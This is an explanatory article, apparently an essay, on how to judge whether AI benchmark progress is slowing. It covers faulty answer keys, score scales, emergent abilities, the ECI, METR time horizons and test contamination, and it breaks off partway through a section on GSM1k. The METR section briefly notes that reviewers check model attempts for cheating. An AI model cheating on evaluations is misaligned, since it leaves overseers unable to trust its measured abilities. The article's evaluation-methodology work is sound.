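| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 points |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 points |
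| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 points |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 points |

All the scores rose, and the models' ranking stayed the same apart from one tie. The exam's faults had lowered scores overall without much affecting comparisons between models.

GPT-5.2's score on the questions whose wording or answer had changed rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. After correction, all seven models did better on these questions than on the exam as a whole, as one would expect if many fairly easy questions had entered the exam only because their answer keys were wrong. But the experts could consult solutions proposed by models when making repairs, which may have biased some of the new answers towards the ones models tend to give.

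The gain on the whole exam was about a quarter of the gain on the changed questions, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had needed a new wording or answer. This puts the apparent ceiling of the original exam at about 75%. If the 689 uncertain questions were all faulty too, the ceiling would be below 50%. The models in the table scored below even that lower figure, so the ceiling alone can't have stopped their progress. Once scores on the original exam pass the high 40s, faulty questions become a possible explanation for any flattening.

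### FrontierMath

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. By October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. That month, its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) tried to estimate how many Tier 1–3 problems the models of the time could ever solve. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, with smaller gains each time the number of runs doubled. Another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no solutions. Together, the models had solved 57% of the problems at least once.

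Epoch AI guessed that these models' score would level off below 70% even with unlimited reruns. It assumed that up to 10% of the problems were faulty and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for the models.

That assumption was far too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When the corrected version came out on 12 June, the figure had risen to 42%. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, staff corrected 123 and removed 5 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the original 50 in Tier 4. The highest achievable scores on the original version therefore appear to have been about 57% for Tiers 1–3 and 62% for Tier 4.

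Broken problems therefore probably caused some of the levelling-off in October 2025. The share of problems that models had solved and the share that were sound were both 57%, but this may be a coincidence. Models can pass faulty problems and fail sound ones, and Epoch AI hasn't said which of the unsolved problems were faulty.

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, but model rankings changed little. The largest published change for a single model comes from a vendor's blog, Digital Applied (2026), which puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at roughly 35% on the original Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the corrected one. That is a gain of about 12 problems on this small test. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems, so the model would have had to solve nearly all of them, unless luck or a change in how the test was run also helped.

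Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 and 88% on the corrected Tier 4. On the original version, an equally capable model could have stalled near 60%, and an observer could easily have mistaken that for a limit on AI's mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page now lists a best score of 100% on the corrected Tier 4. Faulty problems therefore no longer hold scores down in that tier, but it can't measure further improvement by the best model.

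## Choosing a scale for scores near the top or bottom of a test

Even with a good estimate of a test's ceiling, an analyst has to decide how to compare a gain near the top with a gain in the middle. That decision alone can determine whether progress seems to be slowing.

### One series on four scales

Suppose four models released a year apart score 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75% on a test with no faulty questions. An analyst could report the score, the error rate, the average number of questions per error, or the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. For a score of 90%, the log-odds is ln(90/10), or 2.20.

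| Year | Score | Error rate | Questions per error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 10 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 20 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 40 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 1.25% | 80 | 4.37 |

The error rate halves every year, falling from 10% to 1.25% over three years. The score rises by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, which looks like a sharp slowdown. Log-odds rise by 0.75, 0.72 and 0.71, which is almost steady. The number of questions per error rises by 10, 20 and 40, which looks like acceleration.

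The right scale depends on what you want to know. If an insurer uses these models to process 10,000 forms a year and pays staff to fix each mistake, its savings rise in proportion to the score. It has 500 fewer mistakes to fix in the second year, 250 fewer in the third and 125 fewer in the fourth, so its returns are shrinking. If the insurer wants to know how long it can leave the model unsupervised, a better measure is questions per error, which doubles every year.

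Log-odds are useful for measuring how much harder a test a new model can handle. On the S-shaped logistic curve, log-odds equal the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. A rise of 0.7 therefore means that the new model should do as well on questions 0.7 units harder as the old one did on the original questions. This interpretation is reliable only to the extent that scores follow a logistic curve.

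At the bottom of a test, steady growth in log-odds looks like acceleration when scores are plotted in percentage points. If yearly scores are 1.25%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%, the log-odds gains are nearly equal, but the gain in points doubles each year. The error rate is nearly useless here because it only falls from 98.75% to 90%.

### Rescaling and noise

Log-odds stretch differences near 0% and 100%, and they stretch the noise along with them. The standard error of log-odds is

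1/√(n × s(1 − s)),

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, this is 0.14 at a score of 50%, 0.28 at 93% and 0.64 at 98.75%. The last gain in the series above, 0.71, would be smaller than its own standard error of 0.79. The same gain in points, 1.25, is also about 0.9 standard errors, so rescaling has not made it any easier to detect. An unpaired test would need about 1,850 questions to detect it reliably.

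A log-odds chart can turn one or two lucky answers into a large jump. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, going from 99 right answers to 100 adds 0.02 to the log-odds, but going from 196 to 197 adds 0.70. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. Statisticians often avoid this by adding 0.5 to both the right and wrong counts, which gives 5.98 for a perfect score. Adding 0.1 instead would give 7.59, so the exact height of a perfect score on the chart means little.

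### Correcting for guessing and the ceiling

Log-odds are misleading if the analyst treats 100% as the highest possible score when faulty questions have lowered it. If the same four models took a version of the test on which 6% of the questions had wrong answer keys, and lost all of those marks, they would score 84.6%, 89.3%, 91.7% and 92.8%. Their log-odds would rise by 0.42, 0.27 and 0.16 from one model to the next. This looks like a slowdown, but the models are improving on the sound questions just as steadily as before.

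Guessing distorts the other end, because a model that knows nothing gets about 25% on a four-option test. One formula corrects for both:

corrected score = (score − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate).

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this correction on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming, and counted any score below the guessing rate as zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, fitted a simpler curve from 0% to 100%, although it noted that scores on some tests start above 0% or top out below 100%.

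MMLU shows how much the correction can matter. It has four options per question, and its ceiling is about 93%. GPT-4's score of 86.4% becomes (86.4 − 25)/(93 − 25), or 90.3%. The same calculation turns GPT-3's 43.9% into 27.8% and GPT-4.1's 90.2% into 95.9%. The pace of improvement then depends on the scale and on the assumed ceiling:

| Scale | Gain per year, 2020–2023 | Gain per year, 2023–2025 |
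|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 14.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Corrected log-odds, ceiling 96% | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Corrected log-odds, ceiling 93% | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Corrected log-odds, ceiling 91% | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| Corrected log-odds, ceiling 90.5% | 1.20 | 1.34 |

Progress on MMLU slowed by a factor of more than seven in raw points. In log-odds, it slowed by a factor of 2.3 if the ceiling is 93%, but sped up if the ceiling is 90.5%. The lower ceilings are unlikely, since models often pass some of the faulty questions. So progress probably did slow in log-odds, but by far less than in raw points. When the top score is within two or three points of the ceiling, an analyst should repeat the calculation with several plausible ceilings.

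### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests give credit only for a completely correct result. If a task has ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and the model can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing the task is its step accuracy raised to the tenth power:

| Step accuracy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

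Raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 80% adds about 11 points to the task score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 25. Real gains near the bottom of the scale barely change the task score. A model that improved from 50% to 60% on each step would still solve only about one task in 200, so its developer might well conclude that it had not improved.

Near the top, the relationship reverses, and a test of single steps can look flat while models become able to do much longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that under the same assumptions, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is

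H = ln(s)/ln(p),

where p is its step accuracy. For a success rate of 50%, step accuracies of 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75% give about 7, 14, 27 and 55 steps. Each gain in step accuracy is half the size of the one before, but the length of task doubles.

Sinha and colleagues then tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that matched common words to numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, which a one-turn test would not have shown.

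The experiment also showed that the formula's assumptions don't hold. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models did not have this problem. The formula therefore indicates the shape of the relationship, but it is a poor way to predict how a particular model will do on long tasks from its score on short ones.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

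Scores near the bottom of a test sometimes stay flat as models get larger, then rise suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion.

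In another example, researchers misjudged the cause of a flat score. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance using about eight times as much training compute, without a significant change in architecture.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in AI capability come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model has to get five digits right, and its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. The share of completely correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump, even though the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

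"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analyzes GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems. Scores jumped as models got larger when answers had to match exactly, but improved smoothly when measured by token edit distance, which counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. Testing on more problems also showed that even the smallest models did better than chance, so some of their apparent inability had come from having too few problems to detect a low success rate.

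Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic result, because both measures are so common that they could account for most of the list whatever the cause. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, for instance by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly. They concluded that the choice of measure had created some of the reported emergent abilities, but did not claim that such abilities never occur.

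Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. In their 2022 paper, they warned that exact match could disguise gradual gains and showed that on six BIG-Bench tasks the models assigned steadily higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. Wei later objected in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no more use to them than any other wrong answer. Wei also pointed out that nobody had been able to use the smooth measures to predict when the jump would come.

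A smooth measure can also mislead. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance correlated poorly with exact match and stopped improving at larger scales. An analyst who relied on edit distance could have reported a plateau just as the models began to solve the task.

Some flat stretches remain under continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models of several sizes at intervals during training and compared their scores with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and three other tests, the models performed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, they also tracked a continuous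 measure, the probability the models gave to the correct answer, and it stayed flat until the same point.

This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump. The models may still have learned something useful before the threshold, because answering an exam question may take several skills, and a measure of the final answer can miss gains in each of them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models trained on addition from different random starting points still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure, which suggests that some abrupt differences between models are real.

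*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Both sides accept that an all-or-nothing score can stay near zero or near chance while the models improve, and this matters more than the dispute when judging a plateau. An analyst with the models' answers can check for this by scoring individual steps, giving partial credit or adding easier tasks. If several reasonable measures are all flat, the case for a real plateau is stronger.

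### Whether any scale measures equal amounts of ability

Lewis argued in August 2026 that no available scale can settle whether AI progress is slowing down or speeding up. That would require an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Test scores don't have this property, because the same gain in score can add different amounts of usefulness at different points on the scale. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters, whereas an AI that made scientific breakthroughs on 1% of its attempts might already be transformative.

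Log-odds come closest to an interval scale. If every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well, a one-unit gain in measured ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, about 2.7, on every question. Even then, equal gains in measured ability may not reflect equal gains in the underlying ability.

The logistic curve is also an assumption. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted their data about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve). On the straight line, going from 50% to 60% is as big a gain in ability as going from 80% to 90%, but on the logistic curve the second gain is twice as big. The data don't show which is correct, so neither gives an objective answer about which gain was larger.

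Lewis makes similar arguments about the ECI and about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do it, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

Lewis's argument rules out fewer claims than it may seem to. One way to see which is to ask whether a claim would stay true under every order-preserving change of scale, meaning any stretching or squeezing that keeps higher scores higher:

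| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Model B scored higher than model A | Yes |
| No new model has beaten last year's best score | Yes |
| One developer matched another's score eight months later | Yes, because the gap is in months |
| Reaching last year's best score now takes a tenth of the compute | Yes, because the score is the same in both years |
| The gain from 40% to 80% was bigger than the gain from 50% to 60% | Yes, because the first range contains the second |
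| This year's gain was smaller than last year's | No |
| Models are halfway to expert level | No |
| Ability is growing exponentially | No |

A complete halt therefore appears on every order-preserving scale, provided that the test is precise enough to detect an improvement. A slowdown depends on the scale, because for any three rising scores, one such scale makes the second gain larger than the first and another makes it smaller. Progress on MMLU slowed after 2023 when measured in corrected log-odds with a ceiling of 93%. But the corrected number of questions per error rose from 1.4 to 10.3 and then to 24.3, so on that scale the yearly gain more than doubled, from about 3 to about 7.

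Changing the mix of tasks can change how models rank, even though rescaling their scores does not. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* considers a model that solves 40% of the problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers and 20% of the hardest, and another that solves 60% and 5%. Which is better depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

The test is also stricter than everyday judgement requires, because it allows absurd scales, such as one that makes the last question on a school quiz worth more than all the others together. Lewis accepts that people can roughly compare some gaps, citing the larger difference in how democratic the United States and North Korea are than between Iceland and the United States. A slowdown that appears in raw scores, corrected log-odds and questions per error would deserve more confidence than one that appears only in raw scores. This would not help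 with small differences in pace, because plausible scales are likely to give different results.

A scale can be useful for forecasting even if its units don't represent equal amounts of ability, as long as the line fitted to past scores keeps predicting new ones correctly. A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* asked for a case in which past progress followed a straight line on some scale, but the line then failed to predict later progress. However, a forecaster who tries enough scales will find one that makes past progress look straight, so only predictions made in advance are much evidence that the scale works.

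People who need to know how fast AI is improving can often avoid the problem by asking about something they can count. There is no single answer to whether AI is improving more slowly at paperwork, but the insurer can count the forms its staff had to correct and check whether the number fell this year, and whether it fell by less than it did last year.

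## Joining many tests into one long-run measure

No single test suits every generation of language models. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much better than the first. The later reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. A trend over many years therefore has to join easy tests that distinguish older models to hard tests that distinguish newer ones.

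There are two main ways to join many tests into one long-run measure. The ECI links tests through models that were run on more than one of them. The time horizon puts tasks on one scale by how long they take people.

### How the ECI places models on one scale

The ECI uses the S-shaped curve from the first section with one more parameter, a slope for each benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

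where C and D are again ability and difficulty, and a is the slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50% whatever the slope. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 62% if the slope is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 88% if it is 2. A steep slope means that the tasks are about equally hard, so models go quickly from failing most of them to passing most of them. A shallow slope means that the tasks range from easy to very hard.

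Nobody knows these values beforehand, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to reproducing all the scores. For their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. They had to estimate 253 values from the 1,324 scores, which is about five scores per value.

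The scale also needs a zero and a unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's published ECI uses the same method but rescales the numbers.

A small example shows how overlapping results do the joining. Three models have taken an easy test, a hard test or both, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1:

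| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Second | 88% | 27% | 2.0 |
| Third | not taken | 88% | 3.5 |

On the easy test, ability equals the log-odds of the score, so the first model's ability is 1 and the second's is 2. On the hard test, their log-odds are about −3 and −1. One more unit of ability adds two units of log-odds, so the hard test's slope is 2. With that slope, log-odds of −1 mean the second model's ability is half a unit below the hard test's difficulty, which must be 2.5. The third model's log-odds on the hard test are 2, so its ability is one unit above that difficulty, at 3.5.

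The third model never took the easy test, but the formula predicts that it would score 97%. On the easy test alone, the gains would be 15 points and then 9, whereas on the joined scale they are 1.0 and then 1.5.

The result depends heavily on the overlap. If the first model had not taken the hard test, many combinations of slope and difficulty would fit equally well. A slope of 1 would put the third model at 5.0, and a slope of 4 would put it at 2.75.

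Errors in old scores also carry forward. If the second model had been lucky and scored 91% on the easy test, the third model's lead over it would grow from 1.5 units to 2.0, although neither model's score on the hard test had changed. The gap between the first and second models would grow in the same proportion. But the positions of older models that were too weak for the hard test would not change, so recent progress would wrongly look faster than early progress.

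### What the ECI predicts well and badly

In Ho and colleagues' units, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The fitted values reproduce most scores fairly well. They account for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. They also track time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion from ability to time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

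The prediction errors are largest where a developer's models are specialised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models beat the prediction and several Claude models fell short. A single number can't represent this specialisation, so if a developer made its models much better at one kind of work and slightly worse at several others, the index might hardly move.

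Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat. Faulty questions also affect the fit, because the curve rises to 100%. The original FrontierMath was one of the 38 benchmarks, and if its highest achievable score was about 57%, it could not have shown that a model's ability was far above its difficulty.

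The weights are also partly arbitrary. Item response theory, which the ECI borrows from, normally uses each test-taker's result on each question. Ho and colleagues used each model's total score on each benchmark, because many benchmarks publish nothing else. Splitting a benchmark into two halves and reporting them separately would therefore make it count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

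### Whether the choice of tests shapes the trend

Lewis's objection to tests designed around the models available at the time also applies to the ECI, because a series of increasingly narrow tests could exaggerate the index's trend.

The slopes partly address this. In the example above, the hard test was twice as steep as the easy one, so the fit counted each unit of log-odds on it as half a unit of ability. But the fit can only show that a new test is narrow if some of the models that took it also have informative scores on other tests. If the older tests are already saturated when the new one appears, there is little to compare it with.

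The slopes can't correct for which abilities the tests cover. Suppose models improve quickly at mathematics but not at all at negotiation. A negotiation test on which every model gets the same score can't rank them, so developers have little reason to report it and its makers may drop it. The mathematics tests remain, and the index rises at the pace of progress in mathematics. Epoch AI favours benchmarks that are widely used and not yet saturated, and Ho and colleagues accept that their set probably leans towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. This selection could conceal a slowdown in abilities that the remaining tests don't measure.

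Ho and colleagues tested their result by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. The result also changed little when they used a different benchmark to set the scale's zero and unit. These checks make it unlikely that a few odd benchmarks produced the trend. They don't address Lewis's objection, because every random subset comes from the same pool. If the whole pool favours abilities that are improving, nearly every subset will too.

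The estimated rate of progress depended more on the period covered than on the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the rate fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower in those years, or the estimates for early models may be inaccurate because they are based on few scores.

A better answer to Lewis would require a broad set of tasks chosen without looking at how current models did on them, and results for old and new models on every task.

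### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, bases its scale on the time a skilled person needs for a task. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. The version of the suite that METR used from early 2026 had 228 tasks, which took people from a second to just under 30 hours.

METR first times people on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says they are paid $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and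 another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR's reviewers also look for attempts in which the model cheated. The last step is to fit a curve to the model's results:

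chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. For a model with a horizon of one hour and b = 0.6, the curve gives a 70% chance on a 15-minute task and a 30% chance on a four-hour task.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its horizon length, so it isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

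METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/b). In the example it is six minutes. This figure can be misleading as evidence of a plateau. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that the curve can't fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that improves on very long tasks may get a lower 80% horizon. If the model in the example doubled its 50% horizon to two hours, mainly by passing more long tasks, and b fell to 0.45, its 80% horizon would drop to five and a half minutes, even though it might not have got worse at any task.

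### How the time horizon saturated

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before it, had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the wide interval to a shortage of long tasks. The suite had only 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

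The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings. The time horizon was then doubling about every four months, so the interval covered about 15 months of progress. Comparing two models is easier than this suggests, because both attempt the same tasks and their results can be paired. But the suite no longer gave much information about how far ahead the new model was.

A percentage flattens when a test saturates. A time horizon has no upper limit, and what happens to it is that the estimate comes to depend on details of the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried a number of reasonable changes. The hours for the last three rows below follow from the percentage reductions that METR gives for Opus 4.6 or for recent models generally:

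| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10.2 to 10.8 hours |
| Use a different curve | down to about 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | about 8.4 hours, very uncertain |

Counting the short tasks as solved improves the model's record but lowers its horizon by a quarter. Without failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR traced the drop from leaving out public tasks almost entirely to a few tasks in optimising machine-learning code, a kind of work Opus 4.6 was strong at in general. The drop could also suggest contamination, but Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's author suspects that the result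 mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The November 2026 update

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. To address this, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new tasks that were longer and harder in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. These figures are for tasks whose answers a program can check. The update also included more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*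 (2026) reports that models were weaker where the work required judgement.

So the lack of reliable figures above 16 hours had been a limit of the old suite, not of the models, as became clear within six months.

Opus 4.6's result may also have misled people in the other direction. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but after seeing the 12-hour estimate she guessed over 100 hours. The January forecast is much closer to METR's November figure. The comparison is imperfect, since the new tasks differ from the old ones and the year was not over, but it is a reason not to revise a forecast much based on one estimate from a saturated test.

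The ECI offers a rough cross-check. Ho and colleagues' forecast from 2025 passes through about 3.3 units in October 2026, and their conversion,

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

turns this into about 33 hours. The difference between 33 hours and 27 is worth less than 0.1 units, or about a month of progress at the forecast rate. They had fitted the conversion to models with horizons of a few hours at most, so some of this agreement is probably luck.

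### How far to trust the human times

A time horizon measures an AI's ability only as well as the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for the AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was for the models, then fitted a curve relating that difficulty to human time. METR's method assumes the relationship is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they allowed it to bend.

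The time a task takes people and its difficulty for models were closely related over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat. Tasks that take people half an hour were little harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a logarithmic chart. A model that crosses the flat range looks as if it has improved more than it has. This most affects models of the GPT-4 era, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

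This affects METR's published chart less than one might expect. METR fits a straight line, so its figure for a model in the flat range reflects results on tasks of every length and doesn't jump as a more accurate horizon would. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's overall ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's figures almost exactly (R² of 0.996). The early points on the chart are therefore good estimates of ability on METR's tasks, though poor estimates of the horizon in minutes.

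Tasks longer than those in the old suite could include other flat or steep stretches. Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat one. A job that takes a month usually divides into parts that different people can do separately, whereas an hour of debugging does not. If models that can manage 80-hour tasks can also divide up longer projects, horizons could go from weeks to years with little further gain in ability. METR tries to avoid tasks that are only bundles of shorter ones (a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks), but long projects that don't divide may be hard to find. In a steep stretch, horizons would stall while ability kept rising.

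The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated how this uncertainty affects the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

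An error that multiplies all the task times by the same factor can't change the doubling time. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, and each is still double the one before.

It is unclear even whether the horizons are too high or too low. METR's published times leave out people who failed, who might have needed longer than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%. But METR's own correction for noise lowered the horizons of the best models by about 30%, because the tasks that look longest often have overestimated times. Claims about how many hours of work models can now do therefore need a wide margin of error, wider than claims about how often that number doubles.

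An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data to check. Suppose that horizons rose from 1 hour to 16 in 16 months, doubling every four months, but that the people who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones. The long tasks would have taken the short-task group 32 hours. Horizons would then have doubled five times, or every 3.2 months, so the published trend would understate the pace of progress.

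## Retesting models on questions they cannot have seen

A better scale or a longer series of tests is of little use if the models have already seen the answers, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives evidence that some have. The paper examined four public base models, which have been through pretraining but not the usual post-training, by letting each keep writing after it answered a benchmark question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same test, with their answers, although none of them were in its input. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K's test questions and 96% of HumanEval's programming problems, including a typo in one of them.

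ERNIE had the best average of the four models over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. Marking every reproduced question as wrong lowered its average to 68.6%, the worst of the four, and cut its GSM8K score from 91% to 17%. The adjusted average isn't a good estimate of ability either, because the model might have solved many of the reproduced questions without having seen them, so measuring its ability requires new questions.

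Evaluators do this in three ways:

| Design | What it controls | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A newly written twin of an old test | Exposure to the original questions, while keeping style and difficulty similar | The twin may be harder or easier, and it can leak after first use |
| Questions dated after a model's training data ends | Exposure, for any model trained earlier | Difficulty changes over time, and each batch is small |
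| A private test | Exposure, with the same questions for many generations of models | Questions can leak during testing, and outsiders can't check them |

### Writing a twin of an old test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a test that Scale AI built to match GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps. Other people then solved all 2,108 drafts, and the team discarded any draft where their answer differed from the writer's. After a further quality check, the team kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

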